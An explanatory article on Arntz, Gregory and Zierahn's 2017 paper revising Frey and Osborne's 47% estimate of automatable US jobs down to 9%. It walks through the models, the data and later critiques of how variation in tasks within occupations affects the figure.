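# "Revisiting the Risk of Automation" (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2017): How Task Differences Within Occupations Lower the Estimate of Automatable US Jobs

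## The 47 percent estimate that the paper answers

In July 2017 three economists from the Centre for European Economic Research (ZEW) in Mannheim, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, published a four-page article in the journal Economics Letters on how many American jobs machines could do. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017), in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, put the share at 9%. (Catalogues now list the third author under the longer surname.)

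Commentators often compare the paper's 9% estimate with the 47% that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had published four years earlier. In a narrower comparison, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn applied one model to one survey in two ways, first assuming that every worker in an occupation did the same typical tasks and then using what each worker reported doing. The estimated share of automatable US jobs fell from 38% to 9%. The difference between 47% and 38% reflects other differences in data and method.

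All these figures count work with an automation potential of at least 70%, the level Frey and Osborne called "high risk". Automation potential is the estimated probability that machines could technically do a job or an occupation, not that they will. An occupation is a category of work that covers many workers, such as "retail salesperson", while a job is the work one person does.

### The premise: three engineering bottlenecks

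Until 2013, labour economists mostly followed a 2003 rule from David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, which held that computers replace people only in routine tasks, meaning those that follow explicit procedures. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) thought that machine learning had made this rule outdated. They expected machines to take over truck driving and legal writing soon, though both counted as non-routine. They argued that engineers with enough data could already automate almost any task that did not involve one of three "engineering bottlenecks".

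Perception and manipulation is the most physical of the three obstacles. Robots work better in a warehouse, which has room for large wheeled objects, than in a cluttered home. For creative intelligence, generating something new is easier than telling a program what would make it valuable. Social intelligence covers negotiation, persuasion and care, which require reading emotion in real time and common sense that people have trouble putting into words. Frey and Osborne expected all three obstacles to last another decade or two.

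### Seventy labels

Frey and Osborne took their data from O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and requirements of occupations, based largely on surveys of workers and experts. The 2010 version had 903 occupations, which they merged into 702 that matched the official employment statistics. These covered about 138 million jobs and left out about 3% of employment.

No dataset recorded which occupations machines could do, so Frey and Osborne made one by hand. They worked with machine-learning researchers and drew on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, which *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) dates to early 2013. They read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and asked whether the tasks of each could "be sufficiently specified", given big data, for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to perform them. They gave an occupation a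 1 only if they thought all its tasks could be automated, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about, and 37 of the 70 got a 1.

All the later work, including the 2017 article, depends on these labels. Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne, point out that Frey and Osborne never explained how they combined the experts' opinions. They also object to particular labels, such as the 1 given to accountants and auditors, whom O*NET describes as interpreting records and giving advice. Part of that objection is now out of date, because it assumed that AI could not do interpretive work. Their objection to the wording of the question has held up better. They argue that by taking big data as given, the question leaves out the work of collecting it, which is a large part of many skilled occupations.

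### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

To cover the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne needed features that O*NET measures in the same way for all of them. They chose nine that were meant to capture the bottlenecks to automation.

| Bottleneck | O*NET measures |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
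| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

Eight of the nine measure the level of ability or knowledge that the work requires. On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is at the low end, packing oranges quickly is in the middle, and open-heart surgery is at the high end. The ninth, cramped work space, measures how often the work requires being in a cramped space.

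The model was then fitted to relate the nine measures to the labels. It uses the measures to calculate a hidden score f for each occupation, and converts f into a probability with the logistic formula P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). An f of zero gives 50%, and large positive values give probabilities close to 100%. In ordinary logistic regression, f is a weighted sum of the measures. Frey and Osborne preferred a Gaussian process classifier, a more flexible method that assumes, roughly, that occupations with similar measures have similar values of f. This allows the effect of one measure to depend on another, so a measure may matter only when another is high.

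Frey and Osborne tested the method by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the other half, over a hundred random splits. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Gaussian process scored 0.894 and the linear model 0.827. These scores show good agreement with the hand labels, but the test would not detect a consistent mistake in those labels. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2019) later made the same point in *Digitalization and the Future of Work*, writing that each occupation's estimated automation probability is, strictly speaking, the probability that the experts would have classified it as automatable.

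The trained model rated all 702 occupations, including the 70 that experts had labelled to train it, so its ratings could differ from theirs. It rated waiters as at risk, though the experts had thought them safe. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, regard the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, as proof that the model was right. Eatsa shows that a restaurant can operate without waiters, but not that machines can do everything waiters do elsewhere.

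Perception and manipulation, one of the three bottlenecks, hardly seems to protect workers from automation in these results. Manual dexterity averages 36 in the high-risk occupations and only 22 in the low-risk ones, the reverse of what a bottleneck should produce. Coelli and Borland found the same pattern across the full set of occupations for all three measures of perception and manipulation. They suspect this is because work that requires a lot of dexterity tends to require little originality or persuasion. The low-risk occupations therefore owe their rating mainly to the creative and social measures.

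### The 70% cut-off

In the last step, Frey and Osborne classed occupations as high risk if their probability of automation was 70% or more and low risk if it was below 30%, then added up the people employed in each group. High-risk occupations held 47% of US employment, medium-risk ones 19% and low-risk ones 33%. All workers in an occupation went into the same risk group. Retail salespersons, for instance, have an automation potential of 92%, so all of them counted toward the 47%.

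Frey and Osborne's method gives no particular reason to set the cut-off at 70%. Coelli and Borland recalculated the total for other cut-offs, first with Frey and Osborne's probabilities and then with their own, which they estimated by ordinary logistic regression on the same labels and measures. At the 70% cut-off, the total is 48.2% rather than 47% because their data leave out the self-employed.

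| Cut-off | Share of employees, Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Share of employees, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% | 55.7% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 49.3% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% |

Depending on the cut-off, the same labels and model could have produced a headline estimate of anywhere from a third of employees to nearly two thirds. The choice of model matters less here, changing the estimate at the 0.7 cut-off by about six points.

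This is a little surprising, because most of the 702 probabilities lie close to 0 or 1, so a cut-off in between shouldn't matter much. But some large occupations fall in the middle, and 16% of employees work in occupations rated between 0.5 and 0.7. Osborne and Frey see the clustering near 0 and 1 as a sign of a confident model, and think its success on held-out labels justifies the confidence. Coelli and Borland think the clustering is more likely an artefact of the logistic formula and of labels that split almost evenly between 1 and 0. The AUC can't show who is right, because it depends only on whether the model ranks occupations in the right order. It would stay the same if every probability were squeezed towards 50%, even though fewer occupations might then be above 70%.

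### What Frey and Osborne claimed

The 47% estimate concerns technical capability. "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," Frey and Osborne wrote. They said they had left out wages, the price of capital, regulation, political resistance and the general difficulty of predicting technology. They looked only at the mix of jobs that existed in 2010 and gave no date for automation. Five years later they said the study "wasn't even a prediction".

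Readers who took the 47% for a forecast missed the disclaimers in Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper, but Frey and Osborne did suggest a timeline. They wrote that high-risk occupations could be automated over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They also invited readers to treat the probability scale as a rough timeline, with machines replacing workers in the highest-rated occupations "relatively soon".

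### The objection from tasks

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines may be able to do only some of them. Frey and Osborne had partly allowed for this by labelling an occupation 1, for automatable, only if they thought every task in it could be automated. But their method didn't account for differences in tasks between workers in the same occupation. Autor and Handel (2013), in *Putting Tasks to the Test*, had just measured such differences in a representative survey. They found that tasks vary substantially within occupations as well as between them, and that this variation helps predict pay differences among people in the same occupation. If so, a single probability of automation for all bookkeepers will be wrong for many of them.

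In 2018 Osborne and Frey replied that task differences within an occupation probably play a minor role, since a cashier or a taxi driver does essentially the same work everywhere. They added that they had acknowledged this limitation from the start, and quoted a sentence from their 2013 paper about not capturing "within-occupation variation". But the full sentence is about a different kind of variation, which arises when machines take over some tasks and free workers for others.

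Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) took up the objection in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They give two examples from an American survey. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks have an automation potential of 98% in Frey and Osborne's list, but only 24% of them do their jobs without either group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespersons are rated at 92%, but only 4% of them work without either.

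The examples do not quite fit the argument that tasks vary within occupations. If 96% of salespersons deal with colleagues or customers, they are alike in this respect, and the problem would be the rating of the whole occupation. The clerks, who split roughly one to three, are better evidence of variation. Contact with people also does not by itself make work hard to automate. Frey and Osborne had already noted that cashiers and telemarketers interact with people all day without needing much social intelligence.

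### From the OECD paper to the 2017 article

By then other researchers had applied the Oxford probabilities to occupations in other countries, estimating that about 35% of jobs in Finland and 59% in Germany were at risk of automation. They assumed that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere. Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn (2015) dropped that assumption for Germany in *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland*, a report for the German labour ministry. The OECD paper, issued in May 2016 and revised that June, extended their approach to 21 countries.

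"The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries" (2016) uses PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which asks workers how often they do particular tasks. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn estimated how Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities relate to the tasks and other characteristics of American workers, then applied that relationship to workers in other countries. They estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk, both on average across countries and in the United States. The share was lowest in Korea and Estonia, at 6%, and highest in Austria, Germany and Spain, at 12%.

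Arntz and colleagues found that education explains more of the differences between countries in the share of automatable jobs than the mix of industries and occupations, which explains little. Austria's share is about three percentage points higher than the American share because more of its workers have low or middling qualifications, even though Austrians do less automatable work than Americans with the same schooling. Work habits may also matter, since countries where people communicate more on the job tend to have lower shares. All the country figures assume that workers with the same tasks and characteristics have the same automation potential in every country.

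The popular comparison also comes from the OECD paper, which sets its 9% for the United States against Frey and Osborne's 47% and attributes the difference to the variation of tasks within occupations. But the two estimates also rest on different data and models, so the comparison could not show how much of the gap that variation explains. The 2017 article supplied the figure needed to show this, the 38%.

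The article's 38% is easy to confuse with two other figures. The OECD paper gives 38% as the average automation potential of American jobs, not as a share of jobs. In March 2017 the consultancy PwC estimated that around 38% of US jobs were at high risk. Reason's *Good News*, a magazine report on the article, mentions PwC's estimate a few lines before the article's own.

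## How the paper estimates the automation potential of a single job

The 2017 article uses a statistical model to predict a job's automation potential from what the worker reports about the job. In their 2019 chapter, Arntz and colleagues describe the 2016 and 2017 estimates as a single approach. The 2016 OECD paper documents the steps and coefficients of this approach.

### What the workers reported

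The American data come from PIAAC interviews in 2011 and 2012, which covered tasks such as selling, giving presentations and reading manuals. The workers also took tests of literacy, numeracy and problem-solving.

Arntz and colleagues converted the answers about tasks into shares of working time. They replaced "less than once a month" with 1/30, "less than once a week" with 1/7, and so on, then divided each value by the sum of the worker's values. The shares reflect how often a worker does a task more than how long she spends on it. A machinist who uses her hands for seven hours a day and exchanges information for ten minutes gets the same share for both, because she does both daily. A worker who does only one of the listed tasks gets a share of 100% for it, however rarely he does it.

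The sample covers employed people outside the armed forces whose occupation the survey recorded in enough detail. Arntz and colleagues also seem to have dropped workers with incomplete answers, since their reason for excluding Russia was that its complete cases were unrepresentative. In *Digitalisierung der Arbeit*, a 2017 replication for Austria, Nagl, Titelbach and Valkova found that keeping only complete cases cut unskilled labourers from 7.5% of the sample to 1.8%, so they filled in the missing answers instead. A similar loss in the American sample would lower the estimated share of high-risk jobs.

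### Several candidate values for each worker

The model relates tasks to automation potential, which requires a Frey–Osborne rating for every worker. The PIAAC data gave occupations only as 2-digit codes in ISCO, the international classification of occupations, and these codes cover just 43 groups. Frey and Osborne had rated 702 occupations, so each group contains many of them, often with very different ratings.

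Bonin and colleagues plotted the spread of ratings within each group. Nearly all the occupations in the teacher and health professional groups had low ratings, and nearly all those in the assembler and food preparation assistant groups had high ones. For many other groups, such as technicians and personal service workers, the code is a poor predictor of an occupation's rating.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn enter each worker in the data several times, once for every candidate rating, with the same survey answers each time. They do not give each worker the group's median rating because Bonin and colleagues had found that medians pull the ratings towards the middle. Each worker's copies have weights that add up to one, which they multiply by the survey's weights. The copies start with equal weights, so a rare occupation in the group initially counts as much as a common one.

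### The fractional model

The next step is a regression of the candidate values on the workers' tasks and other characteristics. The values are shares between 0 and 1, such as 0.92, so a model for yes-or-no outcomes does not fit them directly, and a straight line could predict values below 0 or above 1. Arntz and colleagues used a method that Papke and Wooldridge (1996), in *Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables*, had developed for the share of employees who join a company pension plan. In its usual logistic form the model is

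E(y|x) = exp(xβ) / (1 + exp(xβ))

Here y is the automation potential, x is the list of a worker's tasks and characteristics, and β is the list of coefficients. This is the same curve that turned Frey and Osborne's hidden scores into probabilities, with the weighted sum xβ as the score. Arntz and colleagues do not name their curve, so the conversions below assume it is logistic.

The fitting procedure chooses the coefficients that maximise the weighted sum of y log G + (1 − y) log(1 − G) over all the copies, where G is the predicted value. Because this expression is linear in y, two equally weighted copies of a worker, with y values of 0.9 and 0.2, have the same effect on the coefficients as a single entry with a value of 0.55. Until the weights change, copying the workers therefore gives the same result as giving each one the average rating of the group.

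### Reweighting the candidates

An expectation-maximization algorithm, a standard way of fitting a model when some data are missing, adjusts the weights. The missing information here is which candidate value belongs to each worker. The algorithm goes through four steps:

1. Fit the model with the current weights.
2. Predict each worker's automation potential. All copies of a worker get the same prediction, because their answers are identical.
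3. Compare the prediction with each candidate, and give more weight to the candidates that are closer to it.
4. Return to the first step, and stop once the weights no longer change.

Arntz and colleagues give the formula for the third step in a footnote to the OECD paper. A candidate's weight is f(ŷ − y) divided by the sum of f(ŷ − y) over all the worker's candidates. Here ŷ is the prediction, y is the candidate, and f is the standard normal density, the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

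Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a worker has candidates of 0.9 and 0.2 and the model predicts 0.6. The distances are 0.3 and 0.4, where the bell curve's heights are 0.381 and 0.368. Dividing each height by their sum gives weights of about 0.51 and 0.49, so this step barely changes them from one half each. Dividing the distances by a standard deviation of 0.3 first would give weights of about 0.60 and 0.40.

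The scaling matters more in extreme cases. If the prediction is 1 and the candidates are 1 and 0, the wrong candidate gets a weight of 0.38 without scaling, because a distance of 1 is not large on a standard bell curve. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it gets less than 0.01. The footnote does not mention scaling, so it is unclear how strongly the algorithm separated the candidates.

Nagl and colleagues also suggest that the OECD paper mistakenly compared the candidates with a prediction that had not been converted to the 0–1 scale and could therefore be negative. In the example, a prediction of 0.6 corresponds to an xβ of about 0.41, which is closer to 0.2 than to 0.9. The weights would then move in the wrong direction, to 0.47 for the candidate of 0.9 and 0.53 for 0.2. When Nagl and colleagues converted the prediction first, they found 9% of Austrian jobs at high risk, compared with 12%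 in the OECD paper, and they attribute the drop to this change.

Their comparison is not a clean test because they also treated missing answers differently. Their task data also look odd. In their US figures, a worker's occupation group explains only 2% of the variation in physical work, while Bonin and colleagues put it at 35% using the same survey.

Weak reweighting would blur the differences between occupations in the same group. For example, a group might contain one occupation rated 0.9 and another rated 0.2, whose workers do quite different tasks. With nearly equal weights, the model learns from a value close to 0.55 for all of them. It can still predict different values for the two occupations if their tasks resemble those of groups with clear ratings, such as assemblers or teachers. Otherwise it predicts about 0.55 for everyone in the group, and no one reaches the 70% cut-off.

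Bonin and colleagues reported in 2015 that reweighting improved the matching only to a limited extent. They took this as evidence that people in high-risk and low-risk occupations do partly similar tasks, and called it a central conclusion. But unscaled weights would hardly change even if the tasks were very different, so the limited improvement is poor evidence of overlap, though the conclusion may still be right.

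### Which tasks raise and lower the estimate

The model for the United States includes 26 measures of tasks. Selling has the largest positive coefficient, at 2.78, followed by using fingers or hands (1.09) and exchanging information (0.81). The most negative coefficients are for presenting (−4.88), reading books (−4.67), influencing people (−4.52) and programming (−4.52). Training others and planning other people's work also lower a job's estimated automation potential.

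These coefficients describe which tasks are common in occupations that Frey and Osborne rated high or low. They contain no new evidence about what machines can do. Selling raises the estimate at least partly because Frey and Osborne gave retail salespersons a high rating.

The results for some social tasks do not match what the engineering bottlenecks would suggest. Negotiation was one of Frey and Osborne's nine measures, but its coefficient in this model is slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Arntz and colleagues write that automation potential is lower in jobs that require cooperation with colleagues, but the coefficient for cooperation is only −0.008 and falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

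The raw coefficients are hard to compare, because most tasks take up only a few percent of a worker's total. The table therefore shows how the automation potential of a job that starts at 50% changes when one input changes and the others stay the same. For tasks, the input changes by one standard deviation, a fairly typical difference between workers.

| Change | Coefficient | New automation potential |
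|---|---|---|
| More selling | 2.782 | 52.2% |
| More use of fingers or hands | 1.085 | 51.7% |
| More presenting | −4.884 | 47.9% |
| More influencing | −4.522 | 46.5% |
| Woman instead of man | −0.034 | 49.2% |
| Higher income | −0.270 | 43.3% |
| Job requires higher education | −0.479 | 38.2% |
| Worker has a university degree instead of low schooling | −0.497 | 37.8% |

No single task changes the estimate by more than a few points, but jobs usually differ in many tasks, and the effects add up. Education has a much larger effect and enters the model twice, as the worker's own schooling and as the schooling the job requires.

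Once the coefficients are settled, the model predicts an automation potential for every worker. Arntz and colleagues compared these predictions with an occupation-level estimate for the same survey, in which each worker keeps all the candidate values for their occupational group. The occupation-level estimate has two tall peaks, one near 0 and one near 100%, much like Frey and Osborne's original. In the job-level estimate, both peaks move towards the middle, the median is 35%, and only 9% of workers have an automation potential of 70% or more.

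Some of this narrowing may come from the regression itself rather than from task differences within occupations. A regression predicts the average for workers who gave the same answers, and averages vary less than the individual values behind them.

### The objection about worker characteristics

In 2018 Osborne and Frey objected that the approach was not really based on tasks, because it relied mainly on the characteristics of workers and firms, including sex, education, age and income. They asked why automation should "discriminate on the basis of worker characteristics". Under this approach, they argued, an accountant would become less automatable by earning more, and a female taxi driver with a doctorate would be safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven for decades.

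The annex to the OECD paper confirms that the model includes all four characteristics. The model has 26 task measures and 16 other inputs, including test scores, firm size and whether the employer is private. The table above shows that some of these other inputs have far larger effects than any single task.

Suppose a male taxi driver with little schooling has an automation potential of 75%. A female taxi driver with a university degree who gave the same answers to every other question would have a potential of about 64%, which takes her out of the high-risk group although her work is identical. Nearly all of the difference comes from the degree, and her sex accounts for less than one percentage point. A doctorate counts the same as any other university degree.

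The effect of income is harder to interpret. The annex defines income as six classes, from the lowest tenth of earners to the highest, but in the summary statistics the variable is either 0 or 1. The coefficient of −0.270 therefore seems to compare higher earners with everyone else, and the annex does not give the income cutoff between the two groups.

There is a case for including such characteristics because PIAAC covers a limited set of tasks, and a worker's education or pay may indicate what else the job involves. They can also help with the matching, since a well-paid graduate in a mixed group is more likely to belong to one of its professional occupations than to a clerical one. This would justify using them to choose between candidate values, but not to give different scores to two people who are known to do the same work.

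Arntz and colleagues did test versions of the model without some inputs, because a few countries lacked the data. Dropping the type of pay (hourly or salaried) or the problem-solving score made little difference to the American results. Dropping both the type of pay and the education a job requires changed them noticeably, which suggests that the results depend heavily on required education. The objection remains because none of these versions left out sex, income or the worker's own education.

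A 2018 study by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, cited in the 2019 chapter by Arntz and colleagues, offers some indirect evidence on whether the objection affects the 9%. Nedelkoska and Quintini also used PIAAC but related selected tasks directly to Frey and Osborne's 70 hand labels, and they put 10% of American workers at high risk. Osborne and Frey had themselves noted that this study left out demographic variables, so a low American figure does not seem to depend on them. Because the study also used different labels and more detailed occupation codes, it cannot show how much the 9% would change if the original model omitted the demographic variables.

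The objection is stronger against the findings about who is at risk. In the OECD paper, 44% of Americans with only lower secondary schooling have high-risk jobs, compared with 1% or fewer of those with university degrees. Arntz and colleagues concluded that workers with little education would bear most of the adjustment costs. But education is an input to the model, so the model partly builds in this gap, as well as the role of schooling in their comparison of countries.

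## Why the US figure falls from 38 to 9 percent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's fitted model could predict the automation potential of any mix of tasks, including one that no worker had reported. For the central test of their 2017 article, they replaced each worker's own answers with the median for each task in that worker's occupation. The model put 38% of American workers at high risk when it used these medians, and 9% when it used each worker's own tasks.

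Arntz and colleagues write that the figure falls "ceteris paribus" (all else equal). Both runs use the same survey and the same coefficients.

Arntz and colleagues attribute 9 of the 38 percentage points between 47% and 9% to data and method, and the other 29, about three quarters, to variation within occupations. The 9 points are a net figure, because the step from 47% to 38% changes the survey, the list of tasks, the number of occupations and the type of model at once. Some of these changes may have raised the estimate while others lowered it, so individual changes could have had larger effects than the total suggests.

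Arnold, Arntz and colleagues (2018), in *No need for automation angst but automation policies*, suggest that workers specialise in different "non-automatable niches within their profession", which could explain the 29-point fall. A description of the typical worker misses these niches because no single niche is typical. Workers may have moved into them as computers took over other tasks. Arntz and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Alexandra Spitz-Oener, who found that routine work had declined mostly within occupations, and much less because routine occupations shrank.

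### How a median can hide the hard tasks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five people share an occupation. The same easily automated work makes up 80% of each person's task total. The other 20% is a single hard-to-automate task, which differs for each person. For example, one gives presentations and another programs. Each hard task has a coefficient of −5, close to the model's actual values for presenting and programming, so a 20% share lowers the worker's index (the weighted sum xβ) by 1.

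For each hard task, four of the five workers report zero, so the median is zero and the "median worker" does none of these tasks.

| Tasks given to the model | Share of hard tasks | Index | Automation potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the five workers | None | 1.4 | 80% |
| Any one of the real workers | 20% of one task | 0.4 | 60% |
| Average of the five workers | 4% of each of five tasks | 0.4 | 60% |

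The 70% cut-off corresponds to an index of about 0.85. All five workers count as high risk in the occupation-level estimate, but none do in the job-level estimate.

The last row of the table shows how much this depends on using medians. Because the index is a weighted sum, the index calculated from the workers' average tasks equals the average of their indices. An occupation-level estimate based on averages would put nobody in this occupation at high risk, even though it also treats the five workers as identical. The hypothetical median worker's tasks add up to only 80% of a job, and this worker is easier to automate than any of the five.

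O*NET's ratings are averages over the people who supplied them, so a skill that only some workers need still raises an occupation's score a little. The 38% estimate uses medians instead, so it does not closely reproduce Frey and Osborne's method in this respect, and some of the 29-point drop may come from that difference. A further run with averages would show how much. Arntz and colleagues report results only for medians, though they conclude that "occupational means" represent workers' tasks poorly.

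Counting by individual job instead of by occupation average could also raise the total, because workers in the same occupation differ. An occupation with an average index of 0.4 adds nobody to the occupation-level count, but the job-level count would include any of its workers with an index above 0.85.

Arntz and colleagues mention medians only for tasks, so it is also unclear whether the test used them for education, income and the model's other inputs. If it did, some of the 29-point fall reflects differences in schooling and pay between colleagues. If workers instead kept their own values for these inputs in both runs, the fall reflects tasks alone.

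### Bookkeepers, salespeople and truck drivers

The 2016 OECD paper takes its real cases, bookkeeping clerks and retail salespeople, from the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative, a survey independent of the PIAAC data behind the 38% and 9% figures. Arntz and colleagues used it because its occupation codes, unlike PIAAC's, were detailed enough to identify bookkeepers.

The clerks and salespeople do not illustrate hidden niches very well. A median hides a task only if fewer than half of the workers do it, and 76% of the clerks and 96% of the salespeople have some contact with colleagues or customers. The median clerk therefore has contact too, unless the clerks divide so evenly between group work and face-to-face contact that fewer than half do each.

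In their 2018 reply, Osborne and Frey doubted that truck drivers' work varies much, and doubted even more that such differences could explain the large gap between 47% and the 14% that a later OECD study had found across its member countries. They complained that the OECD had published no data to show this, and asked for the distribution of exposed workers within each occupation. They did not discuss the 38% figure, which had been published the year before and was roughly the kind of evidence they wanted. Their examples also favour their side, since driving takes up more of a driver's day than any single task does of a manager's.

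Osborne and Frey's better argument is that firms can simplify work to suit a new machine, even if tasks vary a great deal. They noted that farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, but nearly all of them in the developed world eventually adopted the tractor.

In the invented occupation, the five hard tasks add up to one full-time job. A firm that employs all five people could give those tasks to one of them and automate the other four jobs. The job-level estimate of zero therefore holds only if the division of work stays the same. A firm can change that division only if one person can learn all five tasks and the tasks can be separated from the routine work around them.

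Coelli and Borland note that Frey and Osborne's 2013 labelling allowed for task simplification in some cases. The 47% therefore includes some jobs that machines could do only after the work was reorganised, while the 9% is based on jobs as workers described them in 2011 and 2012.

### Thirty-nine occupation groups

Coelli and Borland reject this explanation in a footnote to their 2019 paper. They write that the difference between Frey and Osborne's estimate and the 9% does not seem to come from differences between workers in the same occupation. They attribute it mainly to the limits of PIAAC, which sorts workers into only 39 broad groups and covers a fixed list of tasks. The footnote contains no figures and cites their unpublished manuscript, *Estimating the automation risk of Australian jobs*.

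The broad groups can mix very different occupations. For example, the international classification puts police detectives and insurance representatives in the same two-digit group, business and administration associate professionals. In *The future of employment revisited*, Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023) asked experts in Austria whether machines would take over a significant part of the work in about a hundred common occupations within ten years. For police detectives, 10% said yes, and for insurance representatives, 90% did.

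Arntz and colleagues took medians within each "occupation", but the American PIAAC data only had broad occupational groups. Differences between detectives and insurance representatives therefore count as variation within an occupation, although Frey and Osborne had rated the two separately. Some unknown part of the 29-point drop from 38 to 9 percent is variation that Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate had already taken into account.

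Coelli and Borland argue that PIAAC's task list cannot properly separate routine jobs from non-routine manual ones. The survey has only two questions on physical work, one about long physical effort and one about skilful use of the hands or fingers. An assembler, whose work is routine, and a plumber, whose work is not, could answer both in the same way. The model would then predict a value between their two ratings for both workers, which could put the assembler below 70%.

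Blurring of this sort would help to explain a low job-level figure, but it cannot fully explain the fall from 38% to 9%, because the same blurred model produced both numbers. If the model could not make high predictions, it would not have put 38% of workers above the cut-off when given the median tasks. The objection is therefore stronger against the popular comparison of 47% with 9% than against the article's comparison of 38% with 9%. The main problem with the article's comparison is that Arntz and colleagues took the medians over such broad groups.

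### Austrian experts and two kinds of model

Lorenz and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Their online survey ran from December 2017 to January 2018 and drew 35 responses, 21 from machine-learning experts and academics and 14 from representatives of Austrian companies. They combined the answers with PIAAC and fitted their models to data on German workers, which included detailed occupation codes. They then applied the results to 2,051 Austrians.

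They prepared the experts' answers in two ways. For a binary model, they labelled an occupation 1 or 0 only if at least 75% of the experts agreed, which left 45 occupations. For a fractional model, they kept all the occupations and used the share of experts who said yes. They also ran the fractional model on each occupation's median tasks, as Arntz and colleagues had done.

| Model | Median tasks of the occupation | Each worker's own tasks |
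|---|---|---|
| Binary | Not estimated | 45% |
| Fractional | 20% | 12% |

Reading this as 33 points for the choice of model plus 8 for variation in tasks assumes that a binary model on median tasks would have given 53%, because the two differences have only the 12% estimate in common. Lorenz and colleagues did not run that model, and its result could be quite different. A binary model pushes most predictions towards 0 or 1, so a moderate change in tasks may move few workers across the 70% line.

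The 33-point difference also reflects a change in the input values, as well as in the formula. Three quarters of the experts said yes for general office clerks, so the occupation enters the binary model as 1 and the fractional model as 0.75, barely above the cut-off. Accountants, with 63%, enter the fractional model as 0.63 and are excluded from the binary one. Only 18 of the roughly one hundred occupations had a share of 70% or more, so the fractional model was fitted to few high values.

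Lorenz and colleagues showed how much the contested occupations matter by changing the level of agreement they required to include an occupation. The binary model put 57% of Austrians at high risk with a threshold of 90%, and 24% with a threshold of 50%, which includes nearly all the occupations. Lowering the threshold from 75% to 50% removes 21 of the 33 points without switching to a fractional model. Frey and Osborne labelled only the occupations they felt surest about, which resembles using a high threshold and may have raised their 47% estimate.

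Lorenz and colleagues consider the lower shares more plausible, partly because the fractional model's predictions correlated better with data not used to fit it (0.68, compared with slightly above 0.6 for the other model). This is weak evidence, however, because the two models predicted different things for different sets of occupations.

None of this explains the fall from 38% to 9%, because Arntz and colleagues used a fractional model for both figures. In the matching Austrian comparison, the share falls from 20% to 12%. This supports their finding on the direction of the effect, but the effect is much smaller, removing two fifths of the high-risk group compared with three quarters in the American test. One likely reason is that Arntz and colleagues trained their model on Frey and Osborne's probabilities, most of which are near 0 or 1. The Austrian shares are spread across the middle, so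 fewer workers reach 70% even with median tasks.

### Other low estimates

Three other studies report figures close to 9%, and Arntz and colleagues regard two of them as confirmation. *Automation, skills use and training*, the 2018 OECD study by Nedelkoska and Quintini, is the closest, at 10% for the United States. They fitted their model to Canadian data that distinguish 440 occupations and applied the results to other countries. This partly answers Coelli and Borland's complaint about broad occupational groups, though the task questions still come from PIAAC.

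The study is also hard to reconcile with the results of Lorenz and colleagues. It produced a low figure even though its labels were all 0 or 1, like those in their binary model. The number of inputs may explain the difference. Nedelkoska and Quintini used a selection of tasks that match the engineering bottlenecks, while Lorenz and colleagues used 40 tasks as well as personal and company characteristics. A model with more inputs can separate the labels more sharply, which moves its predictions closer to 0 and 1.

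Osborne and Frey objected that this OECD model had a lower AUC than theirs when predicting labels held out of training. But a lower score is also what one would expect if people in the same occupation do different work, since one bookkeeper's answers are less informative about the occupation's label than a profile of the whole occupation. The score therefore does not show which side is right about task variation. Osborne and Frey's stronger objection is that the study does not demonstrate that this variation caused its low estimate. The 10% and 47% estimates differ in data and model as well as in level of analysis, and the OECD paper of 2016 has the same weakness.

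Pouliakas (2018), in *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market*, found a similar total for Europe using a different survey, so a low figure does not depend on PIAAC. He used the European Skills and Jobs Survey, which interviewed 48,676 employees in 28 countries in 2014. About 14,100 of them had described their jobs in enough detail to be matched with narrow occupations. He linked their answers about skills and tasks to the 70 labels and put about 14% of workers at very high risk. Pouliakas acknowledges that the survey covers some bottlenecks poorly, with no good equivalent for awkward working positions or caring for others. His estimate, too, has no counterpart based on typical tasks, so the effect of task variation cannot be separated from the effects of a new survey and a new set of countries.

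The remaining study, by Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes (2015), put 15% of German workers at high risk. Arntz and colleagues noted in 2016 that this was comparable to their own 12% for Germany, despite a different method. According to Lorenz and colleagues, Dengler and Matthes used a German occupational database to identify each profession's characteristic tasks and calculate what share were routine. This method treats everyone in a profession as having the same tasks, as Frey and Osborne's did, so variation between workers in the same occupation cannot have produced the low figure. It may be low because Dengler and Matthes counted only routine tasks as automatable, a narrower view of what machines can do than Frey and Osborne's.

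## What 9 percent says about employment and about current AI

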